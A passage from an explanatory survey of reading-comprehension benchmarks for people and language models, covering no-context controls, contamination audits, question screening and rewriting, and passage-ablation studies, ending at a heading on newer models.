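Psychologists debated the same problem with human test-takers in the 1990s. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard in the normal test too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

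Freedle and Kostin (1994) argued in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* that Katz's group had exaggerated the role of factors other than the passages. They had tried to predict the difficulty of questions from the SAT and other entrance tests, using 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. Passage features accounted for a substantial share of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while question features accounted for little. They reasoned that passage features wouldn't matter so much if students could largely do without the passages.

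The group's reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), gives most weight to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. It also notes that Freedle and Kostin assumed their question features measured the factors outside the passage. That assumption is doubtful, because a student's general knowledge and skill at combining information from several questions aren't features of a question's wording. Features of the passage can also affect people who never see it, since questions about a familiar subject are easier to guess.

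The two findings are compatible. Suppose students answer 50% of the questions correctly without the passages and 80% with them. The gain on each question could depend on the difficulty of the text, as Freedle and Kostin found, while the same students scored highest in both conditions, as Katz's group found.

Strong readers tend to know more words and draw better inferences, so they would probably score highest with or without the passages, even if everybody read every passage with care. The correlation between the two scores therefore doesn't show that students ignored the passages when they had them. Likewise, if the language models with the highest no-context scores also have the highest full-context scores, the likely reason is that they are more capable generally.

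Powers and Wilson gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the 1994 revision of the SAT, without the passages, and then used a questionnaire to ask about their strategies. The two most common strategies were choosing answers consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These were also the most likely to produce correct answers. The findings rely on the students' own accounts, but a later result is consistent with them. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, report that people guess more answers correctly when more questions belong to the same missing passage, because they can combine information from those questions.

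The bakery item shows how pooling works. The question about Ines doesn't reveal the answer on its own. But if the next question were "Why did Ines's card say that the bread was resting?", a reader could work out that she had sold something other than ordinary bread that day, and would choose the flatbread.

A researcher can test whether a model pools information across questions by running the no-context control twice, once with each question in a separate conversation and once with all the questions on a passage together. If accuracy is higher in the second run, the model is probably using one question to answer another. The two runs also differ in prompt length and format, so a third run with the same number of questions from different passages would help show whether those differences caused the increase.

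Revising the SAT didn't remove the problem. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) covers two parallel forms of the new test. Students again did much better than chance without the passages, and more than 60% of the questions were judged to be flawed.

Able students could answer many questions on both the old and new SAT without the passages, so a correct answer to one of those questions isn't good evidence that a student understood the passage. But the ability to reconstruct a passage's theme from scattered questions is hardly "unrelated" to reading comprehension. Whether the total score is still a fair measure of reading depends on how closely the two abilities correlate across students, which can't be determined from no-passage scores without evidence from other reading tests.

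Evidence of such a link in students wouldn't apply to language models. A model could reconstruct a theme from the questions very well and still fail to find a detail in a long document. The test could also have been in its training data.

### Knowledge and memory

A model that correctly answers the question about slow-boiling eggs without the passage may have learned the physics from many other texts, seen the story about Ines in training, or seen the benchmark file with the question and answer key. All three lead to the same answer choice, so no-context accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

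What to do next depends on why the model answered correctly. If it used general knowledge of physics, only the egg question is affected. If it has memorised the story, every question about that story is suspect, including the ones about Ines that can't be answered from general knowledge. If it has memorised test items, the full-context score may also be too high.

Rewording a question can sometimes show whether a model knows the subject or has only memorized the answer. A model that knows the physics should be able to answer "Why does pasta take longer to cook on a high mountain?" without options, while one that remembers only that the answer to the original egg question is C should fail. Success doesn't rule out contamination, since a model can know the physics and also have seen the test.

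Balepur and colleagues designed a more specific check for memorised items. They kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer, left them blank, or removed them. The model still had to give the letter of the correct option. Nothing in these prompts identifies that letter, so a model can beat the majority baseline only if it has memorised the item. Across the four models, this happened in only one case, and by a small margin, so exact memorisation is an unlikely explanation for their choices-only scores.

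The check is easy to add to any multiple-choice reading benchmark, but it detects only one kind of memorization. It would miss a model that had memorized the text of the correct answer but not its letter, or one trained on a copy with the options in a different order.

### When the training data can be searched

The most direct way to find out where a model's answer came from is to search its training data. Companies rarely publish this data, but nanochat, a family of small language models, was trained on an open collection of 97 million educational web documents. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) sorted the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and SQuAD by whether the collection contained the answer.

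For each question, a keyword search retrieved up to 100 training documents. Another model then took the documents that contained the correct answer word for word and checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. This check matters because many matches are accidental. For example, "South Carolina" is the answer to a question about a basketball championship, and the search found it in a text about a different game. After the check, 66% of the Natural Questions and 71% of the SQuAD questions had an answer in the training data.

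The results for one model of 1.9 billion parameters on SQuAD were:

| Passage | Marking | Answer in the training data | No answer found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact wording | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| Original | Exact wording | 67.2% | 55.4% |
| Original | Judged by another model | 73.6% | 68.8% |

Without the passage, the model answered almost no questions correctly unless the answer was in its training data, so very little of its no-context score comes from clues or inference. This is expected with a small model and a free-answer format, which gives the model no options to compare.

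The model failed on most questions whose answers were in its training data. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when an answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Models with about 560 million parameters answered roughly 1% of questions correctly at best, whether the answers were common or rare. Finding a benchmark's answers in the training data is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a particular model can recall them.

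The model also did better with the passage when the answer was in its training data. Gu and colleagues interpret this as knowledge and text complementing each other, but some of the difference probably comes from how they sorted the questions. They searched the training data for the answer's exact wording, so unusually worded answers would more often have been classed as absent, and exact-match scoring would also penalise them. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 5 when another model judges the answers, which fits this explanation. Under exact-match scoring, the passage raised scores by nearly the same amount in both groups, at 56 and 54 points.

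Gu and colleagues also ran an irrelevant-context control. Given only a passage that did not contain the answer, another model of the same size scored 15.4% on the SQuAD questions whose answers were in the training data, compared with 16.9% with no passage.

*NanoKnow* doesn't separate a widely known fact from a memorised passage. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the training collection includes a lot of Wikipedia text, so some of the documents that supplied an answer may be the SQuAD passages themselves. A researcher with access to the data could search separately for the fact in other documents, for sentences from the passage, and for the wording of the question. If only the first search finds anything, general knowledge is the natural explanation.

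### Auditing a model whose training data is secret

For most models, researchers can only look for indirect signs of contamination. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing two predictions of the next token at a chosen position in a document. For the first, the model's input is the document up to that point. For the second, excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset precede that text.

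If the model has never seen the dataset, the excerpts should help, because they show its style and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the document, it can already continue it correctly, and the excerpts are more likely to interfere. The contamination score amounts to

score = predictions made worse / (predictions made worse + predictions made better).

One example used a small open model and two patent texts. For the text in the model's training data, the excerpts made 11 predictions worse and 2 better, a score of 0.85. For the other, a patent from 2025, after the model was trained, they made 1 worse and 10 better, a score of 0.09.

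Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing every word would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from words that the document shares with the excerpts. With 100 documents and two predictions at each position, an audit takes 3,200 queries.

The audit was tested on 11 open models with known training data. Given one dataset that a model had seen and one that it hadn't, the audit scored the seen one higher about 95% of the time. Three earlier methods that also need only the model's output managed 56% to 73%. For single documents, a smaller test with the same settings gave about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The audit can therefore help assess whether a model has seen a benchmark as a whole, but it is too unreliable to decide which questions to throw out. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so differences in style or topic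 may account for some of the audit's success.

The method largely fails on the commercial and other large models that people most want to audit. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had very probably seen did not score clearly higher than material from 2026. MMLU has been public for years, but it scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models. The models may still have seen MMLU, because a strong model predicts familiar kinds of text well with or without the excerpts, so few predictions change and the score depends on those few. Lau and colleagues say that output alone cannot prove that a model trained on particular data.

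It makes sense to audit a reading benchmark's passages and questions separately. A high score for the questions would be much more worrying than a high score for Wikipedia passages, which would be unsurprising and wouldn't show whether the questions had leaked. If the audit is inconclusive, a researcher can change the facts in the passage so that neither general knowledge nor memory of the original gives the new answer.

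Models can also answer questions from image benchmarks without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described details of images they had not received more than 60% of the time, including licence plates and signs of disease. Their reasoning traces resembled those of a model that had received an image, so such traces are not proof of where an answer came from. GPT-5.1's accuracy mostly fell when the prompt said that the image was missing and told the model to guess, so a no-context control that announces the missing passage may underestimate what a model can answer without it. Naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the images on two benchmarks. Asadi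 and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from the datasets and to leaked test questions. The name may also have helped by revealing the topic, since "MicroVQA" indicates that the question is about microscopy. To test for this in a reading benchmark, a researcher could run the no-context control once with the benchmark's own name and once with the name of a similar benchmark. A higher score with the correct name would suggest that the model has some memory of the benchmark.

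## Dropping, rewriting or replacing questions that fail

When models can answer a question without its passage, the benchmark's builder can drop the question, rewrite it or its passage, or replace both with new material. Dropping the question takes the least work because nobody has to write anything.

### Screening rules

Eltahir and colleagues screened the QuALITY benchmark with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 26B. Each model answered the four-option questions without the passages, and the researchers dropped every question that at least two of the three got right. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions. If all three models had guessed blindly on every question, the rule would have removed

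3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 15.6%.

Luck explains some of the removals but can't explain most of them. The rule keeps about 84% of the questions on which all three models guess. Since it kept only half the benchmark, such questions made up at most about 60% of the original set. Up to 9% of the benchmark, or some 370 questions, may therefore have been dropped only because two models guessed correctly.

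Other benchmarks use different rules. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) is much stricter. It showed three models only the correct solution, a wrong one and the option "Cannot be determined", and removed the question if any of them picked the correct solution. *RECON* uses the two-of-three rule but tells the models to abstain unless they are confident.

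| Benchmark | Rule for dropping a question | Dropped | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* | One of three models right, options only | 42.5% | 70% |
| QuALITY | Two of three right, no passage | 49.7% | 15.6% |
| *RECON* | Two of three right, no case file, may abstain | 11.8% | Near zero if models abstain |

The Korean physics figure is below the guessing rate, so the models must often have chosen "Cannot be determined". Letting models abstain makes good questions less likely to fail because of lucky guesses, but in any no-context run it also hides the answers models would give if they had to choose.

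### How screening changes a benchmark

A screened benchmark is free of guessable questions only for the models used to screen it, and perhaps for similar models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. These questions have no passages, so Ovcharov withheld the question text and showed only the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times with the options in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the items it got right at least five times.

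On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in a later run. Ovcharov found no evidence that memorised questions explained these scores. Ten of the twelve models in the first test gained at most 1.5 points from the content of the options, after correction for their bias towards certain letters. The screening therefore worked for most models but not for the strongest.

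Qwen3-8B, a small model that was not used in the screening, still scored 33% without the passage on the QuALITY questions that Eltahir and colleagues kept. A screened benchmark goes out of date as models learn more.

Haiku scored below chance because the screening kept items on which it tends to pick a wrong option. The screening also lowers the scores of models that tend to pick the same options as Haiku. Ten of the twelve other models picked the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were independent. Eltahir and colleagues excluded their three screening models for the same reason when they measured how much accuracy on QuALITY depends on the passages.

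Screening also changes what a benchmark covers. Ovcharov's rule kept 74.3% of the questions on administrative law and 61.4% of those on general legal knowledge. In a reading benchmark, the same rule would probably remove many questions like the one about slow-boiling eggs and keep more of those about arbitrary details, such as the altitude of Ines's village.

### A more careful screening procedure

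Repeated trials and a wider choice of models reduce these problems.

1. Screen with models from several developers, including the strongest available.
2. Ask each question at least eight times per model, with the options in a different order each time. A model that guesses afresh each time gets five or more of eight right on only 2.7% of questions.
3. Use other models for the benchmark's published scores, and label any result from a screening model.
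4. Run the no-context control on the kept questions with a strong model that the screening didn't use.
5. Publish the date, the models and the number of correct trials for each question, and repeat the screening when much stronger models appear.

Asking a model the same question several times filters out lucky guesses only if its guesses vary. A model that knows nothing about the answer may still prefer the wording of one option, whatever order the options are in, and it will then be right every time on about a quarter of such questions. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items and never right on 3,517, so many of its preferences were stable. Agreement between different models is better evidence of a real clue, though models that share preferences can also agree on the right answer by chance.

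### Pooling the answers

Eltahir and colleagues also propose a remedy that keeps the questions and changes the format. In answer pooling, the model gets several questions on the same passage and one shuffled list of all their options. It must assign an option to each question and may use each option only once. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries. The probability of guessing all five answers falls from 1 in 1,024 to

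1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 1 in 1.9 million.

Pooling the options from several questions makes elimination harder, because the wrong options for one question compete with the right answers to the others. On QuALITY, pooling lowered the accuracy of the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 95.5% to 92.3%, and of Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The paper calls this difference the "elimination credit", the marks a model had earned by ruling out options.

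The drop could also come from the longer and more complicated task. To check, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every text model then scored at least as well as in the ordinary test. The format is therefore unlikely to lower scores much, but this test could miss a small effect because answers about another story are easy to dismiss.

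Pooling doesn't make a question depend on its passage. Models lost 37% of their pooled accuracy when the passages were removed from RACE, less than the 43% they lost in the ordinary test. Their pooled score without the text was therefore roughly 48%, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 16 options. The form of the questions may help, since a "why" question rules out every option that names a place. Models also see all the questions at once and can use them to piece together the story.

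This format needs several questions per passage, and screening can leave too few. The two-of-three rule marked 64.4% of RACE questions for removal, so Eltahir and colleagues left RACE unscreened. Pooling can also create a second correct answer. A check with three models flagged 7.5% of the pooled QuALITY questions because another option in the list also seemed to fit.

### Screening tests for people

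A no-context trial with pupils is expensive, and many developers of school reading tests skip it. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes having language models answer the questions without the passages instead. It demonstrates this method on 79 questions about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading test for children aged about ten, and calls the method a "crude AI-equivalent" of a trial with pupils.

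The main difficulty is that a model's background knowledge differs from a child's. A model can explain why eggs take longer to cook in the mountains, but many ten-year-olds would need the passage. Dropping every question that a model can answer without the passage could remove good questions for them. Pupils may also be able to answer without the passage when a model can't, because they may connect the question with things from school or local life that the model doesn't.

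In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared models' answers with people's. The two agreed better on reading questions than in other subjects, but the correlations were not very strong overall. The researchers advise against using models to pilot educational tests zero-shot, that is, without first showing them examples of the task.

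Models are still useful for deciding which questions to try out on pupils first. A developer could give a small group of pupils the flagged questions and a random sample of the others, all without the passages. The random sample would show how many bad questions the models had missed. The pupils could also explain how they chose their answers, as the students did for Powers and Wilson.

### Testing for memorised answers with a contradictory question

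Rewriting keeps the benchmark's size and topics, but each change can introduce new errors. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions that models may have memorised, then rewrites the passages so that the old answers become wrong.

One of Fang and colleagues' tests keeps the passage and changes the question so that the original answer should no longer be correct. For the bakery item, the new question might be "What did Ines do when the supply van arrived on time?" The passage doesn't say, and the model may reply "I don't know". If it still answers that she baked flatbread, they count this as a sign that it relies on a memorised answer.

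The results on HotpotQA don't fit that interpretation well:

| Model | Correct without the passage | Original answer to the contradictory question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 29% |

Careless reading probably explains many of the wrong answers in the last column. The original answer is still in the passage, so a model that overlooks the change in the question can copy it. If memory were the cause, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 should have given the most wrong answers, because they answered the most questions without the passage, but they gave the fewest. Asking the contradictory question without the passage as well would help to separate memory from careless reading.

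### Rewriting the passages

Fang and colleagues flag a question if the model answers it without the passage, gives the original answer to the contradictory version, or gets a paraphrase of the question wrong. With DeepSeek-R1 as the test model, this rule flagged 61% to 81% of the questions in four benchmarks. The rule is very broad because a model can get a paraphrase wrong simply by misreading the passage.

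For each flagged question, the procedure has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers the question and explains its reasoning, and a search uses that explanation to find the relevant parts of the passage.
2. The model tries to answer from those parts alone, and the search continues until it succeeds.
3. A model invents a different answer and rewrites the evidence to support it, in several versions.
4. The program puts the version with the best score back into the passage.

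The score is the reduction in the question's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its wording is to a model. Fang and colleagues treat a large reduction as a sign that the new text contradicts what the model learned in training. A large reduction seems more likely to show that the text fits the question well, which is still useful.

Most scores fell after the rewriting. On HotpotQA, when the new answer was deliberately misleading, exact-match accuracy dropped from 69% to 45% for GPT-4o and from 60% to 33% for Claude 3 Haiku. Fang and colleagues attribute such drops to the loss of memorised answers. But with a random new answer, GPT-4o scored 49% and Claude 43%. A memorised answer would be wrong in both versions, so memory can't easily explain why the misleading version was harder. The rewritten passages may have been less consistent, for example because a sentence elsewhere still supported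 the old answer. People would need to answer a sample of the rewritten questions to show that the passages still make sense.

Rewording only the questions and options is cheaper, but it offers less protection. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark on ten models, which they deliberately trained on the original questions. They used two measures:

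- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an untrained model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and updated versions.
- *Resistance* is the share on which a model gets the same result on the updated version before and after training on the original.

Small changes, such as synonyms, kept fidelity high but hardly improved resistance, while larger changes tended to improve resistance but lower fidelity. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks. One reworded version of "At what age can you vote?" added that the question was about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

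Rewriting the wrong options can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov tried this on the Ukrainian questions, accuracy from the options alone fell to 16.8%. A score that far below chance (25%) is as much a sign of a clue in the options as a score above it, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks right.

### Replacing passages with invented ones

New passages about invented people and events keep a model from already knowing the answers, at least at first. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had writers invent 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words, each with five questions. The workers' listed rates come to 620 rupees per document, or about 11 million rupees (some $130,000) in total, excluding the contractor's charges.

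The researchers ran a no-context control and measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. GPT-4o's recall was 8.6% without the documents and 60.9% with them. On TriviaQA, whose questions concern real facts, its recall was 93.0% without the documents and 86.8% with them.

Questions about an invented document can still be guessable. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a recall of 34.7% without the RepLiQA documents, although only 0.02% of its answers matched exactly. Long answers explain part of this recall, since they contain more words that can match by accident. But some questions can also be answered from general knowledge. One asked what a fictional Dr. Moreno had said about lack of sleep and mental health, and the answer was that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety. Another asked what a banshee is an omen of.

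Some documents also contain fragments such as "Skipped as per the requirements". These look like output from a language model, although the instructions forbade using one. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have contributed to some of the text.

The documents stop being novel once they are published, because developers can then include them in training data. Monteiro and colleagues therefore divided the benchmark into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first part as leaked even before its release, because they had sent it to commercial models for testing. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), a study of systems that answer from documents, used the part released in April 2025 to make it harder for models to answer from memory. That choice was sensible at the time, but models trained since may have seen that part. The invented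 documents in CL-bench will lose their novelty in the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested how training on RepLiQA changes models' results. After one pass through the questions, mixed with 20,000 other examples, results changed on an average of 29% of the questions. After three passes through RepLiQA alone, they changed on 40%. Keeping the documents private delays training on them, but outside researchers then can't inspect the questions. Sending private documents to a company's model also exposes them, unless the company agrees not to keep them. Benchmark builders who rely on new documents have to keep paying for more.

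### Keeping the questions and reporting two scores

A builder can also keep every question, label those that models answered without the passage, and report separate scores for the labelled and unlabelled groups. Ovcharov's results show what a single score on the kept questions would hide. These are the scores on a sample of the items, with the questions shown as usual:

| Model | Kept questions | Dropped questions |
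|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 90.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.5% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 leads Sonnet by about 17 points on the whole examination, with the two groups of questions weighted by size, and by 22 points on the questions kept after screening. Sonnet scores lower on the kept questions, but the drop doesn't measure how much clues inflated its original score, because the kept questions may also be harder. Reporting scores for both groups lets readers see the difference and look for its cause.

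Labels are also easier to revise than deletions. If the builder publishes how often each screening model answered each question correctly, other researchers can choose a stricter or looser cut-off and add results from newer models. Scores on the full benchmark remain comparable with older ones. If a model guesses an answer by luck, the question may move to a different group, but it stays in the benchmark.

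Dropping failed questions makes the most sense before a benchmark is published, when no earlier scores depend on them and the builder can write new ones to restore the balance of topics. It also saves computation and produces a single score. This matters because people who compare models often look only at the headline score, which barely measures use of the passages if most questions are like those in RACE. For a published benchmark, it is usually better to keep the questions and make the score on the unlabelled group the headline result. Questions with a wrong answer key or two correct options should be dropped in either case.

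## What a near-chance control score does not prove

If models score at chance on a benchmark's questions without the right passages, their correct answers depend on the passages, but not necessarily on what the passages mean. The word-counting program that solves the bakery item also drops to chance in both controls, although it comprehends nothing. A test of comprehension still needs near-chance control scores, because answering a question is no evidence of reading if it can be answered without the passage.

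### A label split between two code words

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets that isolate this gap. They started from SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model decides whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The premise corresponds to the passage in a reading benchmark, so a model trained only on the hypotheses is a no-context control.

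In one dataset, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the label itself, such as "Contradiction". A model given only the hypothesis can't get more than a third of the answers right, but a model also given the premise can get them all right by copying it.

A premise-only model would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues then encoded the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, and only the pair determines the correct label. In the most extreme version, a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis stays at chance, while a model given both can score 100%.

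The smallest version needs two code words on each side. Imagine a yes-or-no reading test in which every passage opens with "Today" or "Once" and every question with "Did" or "Was". The answers follow this pattern:

| | Question opens with "Did" | Question opens with "Was" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage opens with "Today" | Yes | No |
| Passage opens with "Once" | No | Yes |

Each cell holds a quarter of the questions, and the questions contain no other clue. Without the passage, "Did" goes with "yes" half the time and so does "Was", so no model can beat 50%. In the irrelevant-context condition, half the replacement passages open with the same word as the original and half with the other word, so a program that follows the table also scores 50%. With the original passage it scores 100%. In the terms of information theory:

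I(answer; question) = 0, I(answer; passage opening) = 0, I(answer; both) = 1 bit.

The context gain is 50 points, the most that a balanced yes-or-no test allows, even though the program only has to recognise four words. A stronger model would do no better on the controls, because they leave out half of the code.

To see whether something similar happens by accident, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI. It scored 88.3% with the premise and hypothesis, and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had missed. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the premise described a boy smiling at a camera. The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone. With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training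 examples also paired a camera with a crying child.

The effect is modest, and SNLI fails the control, since a hypothesis-only score of 70% is far above chance. SNLI is meant to test whether one sentence follows from another, and a camera doesn't rule out tears, so "camera" is a shallow cue even though people facing a camera usually smile. Real datasets can therefore contain shallow patterns that appear only when a model sees something from both parts of the input.

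### Matching words and reading one sentence

In practice, the more common problem is a question that needs its passage but requires very little understanding of it. SQuAD is the clearest example. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only model scored almost nothing on it, partly because of the answer format. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) found that the passage sentence sharing the most words with the question contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, although the passages averaged about five sentences.

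The type of answer a question calls for can also be enough to find the answer in the passage. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage excerpt has only one date, November 2014, and a neural network of the time found it when the question was reduced to the word "When". Across SQuAD, the network scored 77.2 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) with whole questions and 25.0 with only their first two words.

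The researchers then separated out "hard" questions, which the network got wrong from two words and whose answers were not in the most similar sentence. On SQuAD's hard questions, its score fell from 77.2 to 45.2. Selecting questions partly by the network's own failures caused some of this fall. The selection had the same effect on the different network used for the multiple-choice benchmarks. On MCTest, a set of four-option questions about short stories, that network scored 4.3% on the hard questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

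The hand-labelled sample is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an old network. Sugawara and colleagues took 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each of 12 datasets and recorded the least demanding skill sufficient to answer each one. Among the valid SQuAD questions, word matching was enough for 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones. For RACE, the figures were 17% and 7%. Estimates weighted by the size of the easy and hard groups are about half of SQuAD and a tenth of RACE, which is a large difference, though the samples are small.

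SQuAD does well in the no-context control and RACE does badly, but more of RACE's questions require inference or information from several sentences. A builder who chose between them by the control score alone would therefore pick SQuAD, whose questions are less demanding.

Counting the words that a question shares with its passage is an easy first check. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a content-word overlap of 49% for SQuAD and 38% for OneStopQA, another reading dataset. It also compares overlap in the relevant part of the passage with overlap in the rest. This comparison is more informative, because overlap helps to locate an answer only if it is concentrated in the relevant part. In OneStopQA, overlap differed little between the two parts.

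A benchmark builder can also remove the word overlap between the question and the text. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a long text contains a sentence such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Matching words won't find the sentence. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so the question also tests some general knowledge, but the model still needs only one sentence from the text to answer it.

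### Damaging the passage on purpose

A year later, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, turned such checks into a general method called ablation. A researcher removes whatever a particular skill works on and sees whether the model still answers correctly. If f is the model, x a question with its passage, y the correct answer and σᵢ the change that removes what skill i needs, then

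f(x) = y and f(σᵢ(x)) = y

means that the question is solvable without skill i. One successful model is enough to show this. If the model fails, the question may require the skill, or a different model may manage without it. The no-context control has the same asymmetry.

They trained BERT-large, a strong model at the time, on ten datasets and tested it on 12 kinds of altered input. These are some of the results, in F1 for SQuAD and HotpotQA and in accuracy for the two four-option benchmarks:

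| What the model saw | SQuAD | HotpotQA | MCTest | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 91.5 | 63.6 | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 56.2 | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 50.3% | 52.1% |
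| Every word replaced by a coded tag | 61.2 | 16.8 | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| No passage | – | – | 32.5% | 41.0% |

On MCTest, BERT scored 32.5% in the no-context control, fairly close to the chance level of 25%. But it still scored 70.6% when given the passage with the words of each sentence in random order. The intact passage raised its score by 55 points, and the shuffled passage raised it by 38. With the passage and options but no question, BERT scored 61.6%. A likely reason is that the wrong options appear less often in the passage than the right one, which the 2018 study had proposed as an explanation for similar results.

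For the coded tags, the researchers retrained BERT on passages and questions in which tags such as "@noun27" replaced all the words. One SQuAD question asked to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. BERT correctly answered "@noun27 @noun28 @noun29", the code for Saint Bernadette Soubirous, using only the pattern of tags around the answer. BERT could hardly do this on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

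HotpotQA held up better because its questions combine facts from several paragraphs and its passages include distractor paragraphs. Removing the distractors raised the score on coded tags from 16.8 to 56.4. The one-sentence row extends Kaushik and Lipton's last-sentence test on the Children's Book Test.

Sugawara and colleagues mostly report losses as a share of the original score, which makes a damaged passage look more useful than it was. Shuffling all the words in RACE's passages lowered BERT's score by 25%. But BERT got 41.0% with no passage, so the intact passages had added only 27.8 points and the shuffled ones 10.7. Shuffling therefore removed 62% of the gain from the passages. Any ablation score should be compared with the no-context score as well as the original one.

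The shuffling also preserved some word order in SQuAD and HotpotQA. A model can only select an answer that is still intact, so the researchers shuffled chunks as long as the answer. With a three-word answer, each chunk kept three words in order.

### Whether people could still answer

A model may score high on damaged passages either because the questions are easy enough that any reader could still answer them, or because it uses a pattern that people don't notice. One study tried to separate these explanations using 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE, all of which BERT answered correctly with the original passage. Annotators judged whether the damaged text still gave a reasonable basis for each answer.

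| Change to the passage | SQuAD: people | SQuAD: BERT | RACE: people | RACE: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7 | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70% | 70.5 | 75% | 85% |
| All words shuffled | 40% | 53.3 | 30% | 75% |
| Coded tags | 70% | 77.6 | 10% | 25% |

The annotators found a basis for nearly every answer in the content words alone, so these questions don't depend on words such as "the" and "of". They could often guess the missing words but judged that the answers didn't require them.

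The largest gap is on RACE with all words shuffled, where people could answer 6 of the 20 questions and BERT answered 15. The researchers suspect that BERT used clues in the options and their relation to the passage. The no-context score supports the first part of that explanation. If BERT's correct answers without a passage were all to questions it normally gets right, they would make up about 60% of those questions (41.0 / 68.8). BERT would then have answered about 12 of the 20 without the passage, and the shuffled words would account for only the other three of its 15 correct answers.

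### Repeating the ablations on newer models

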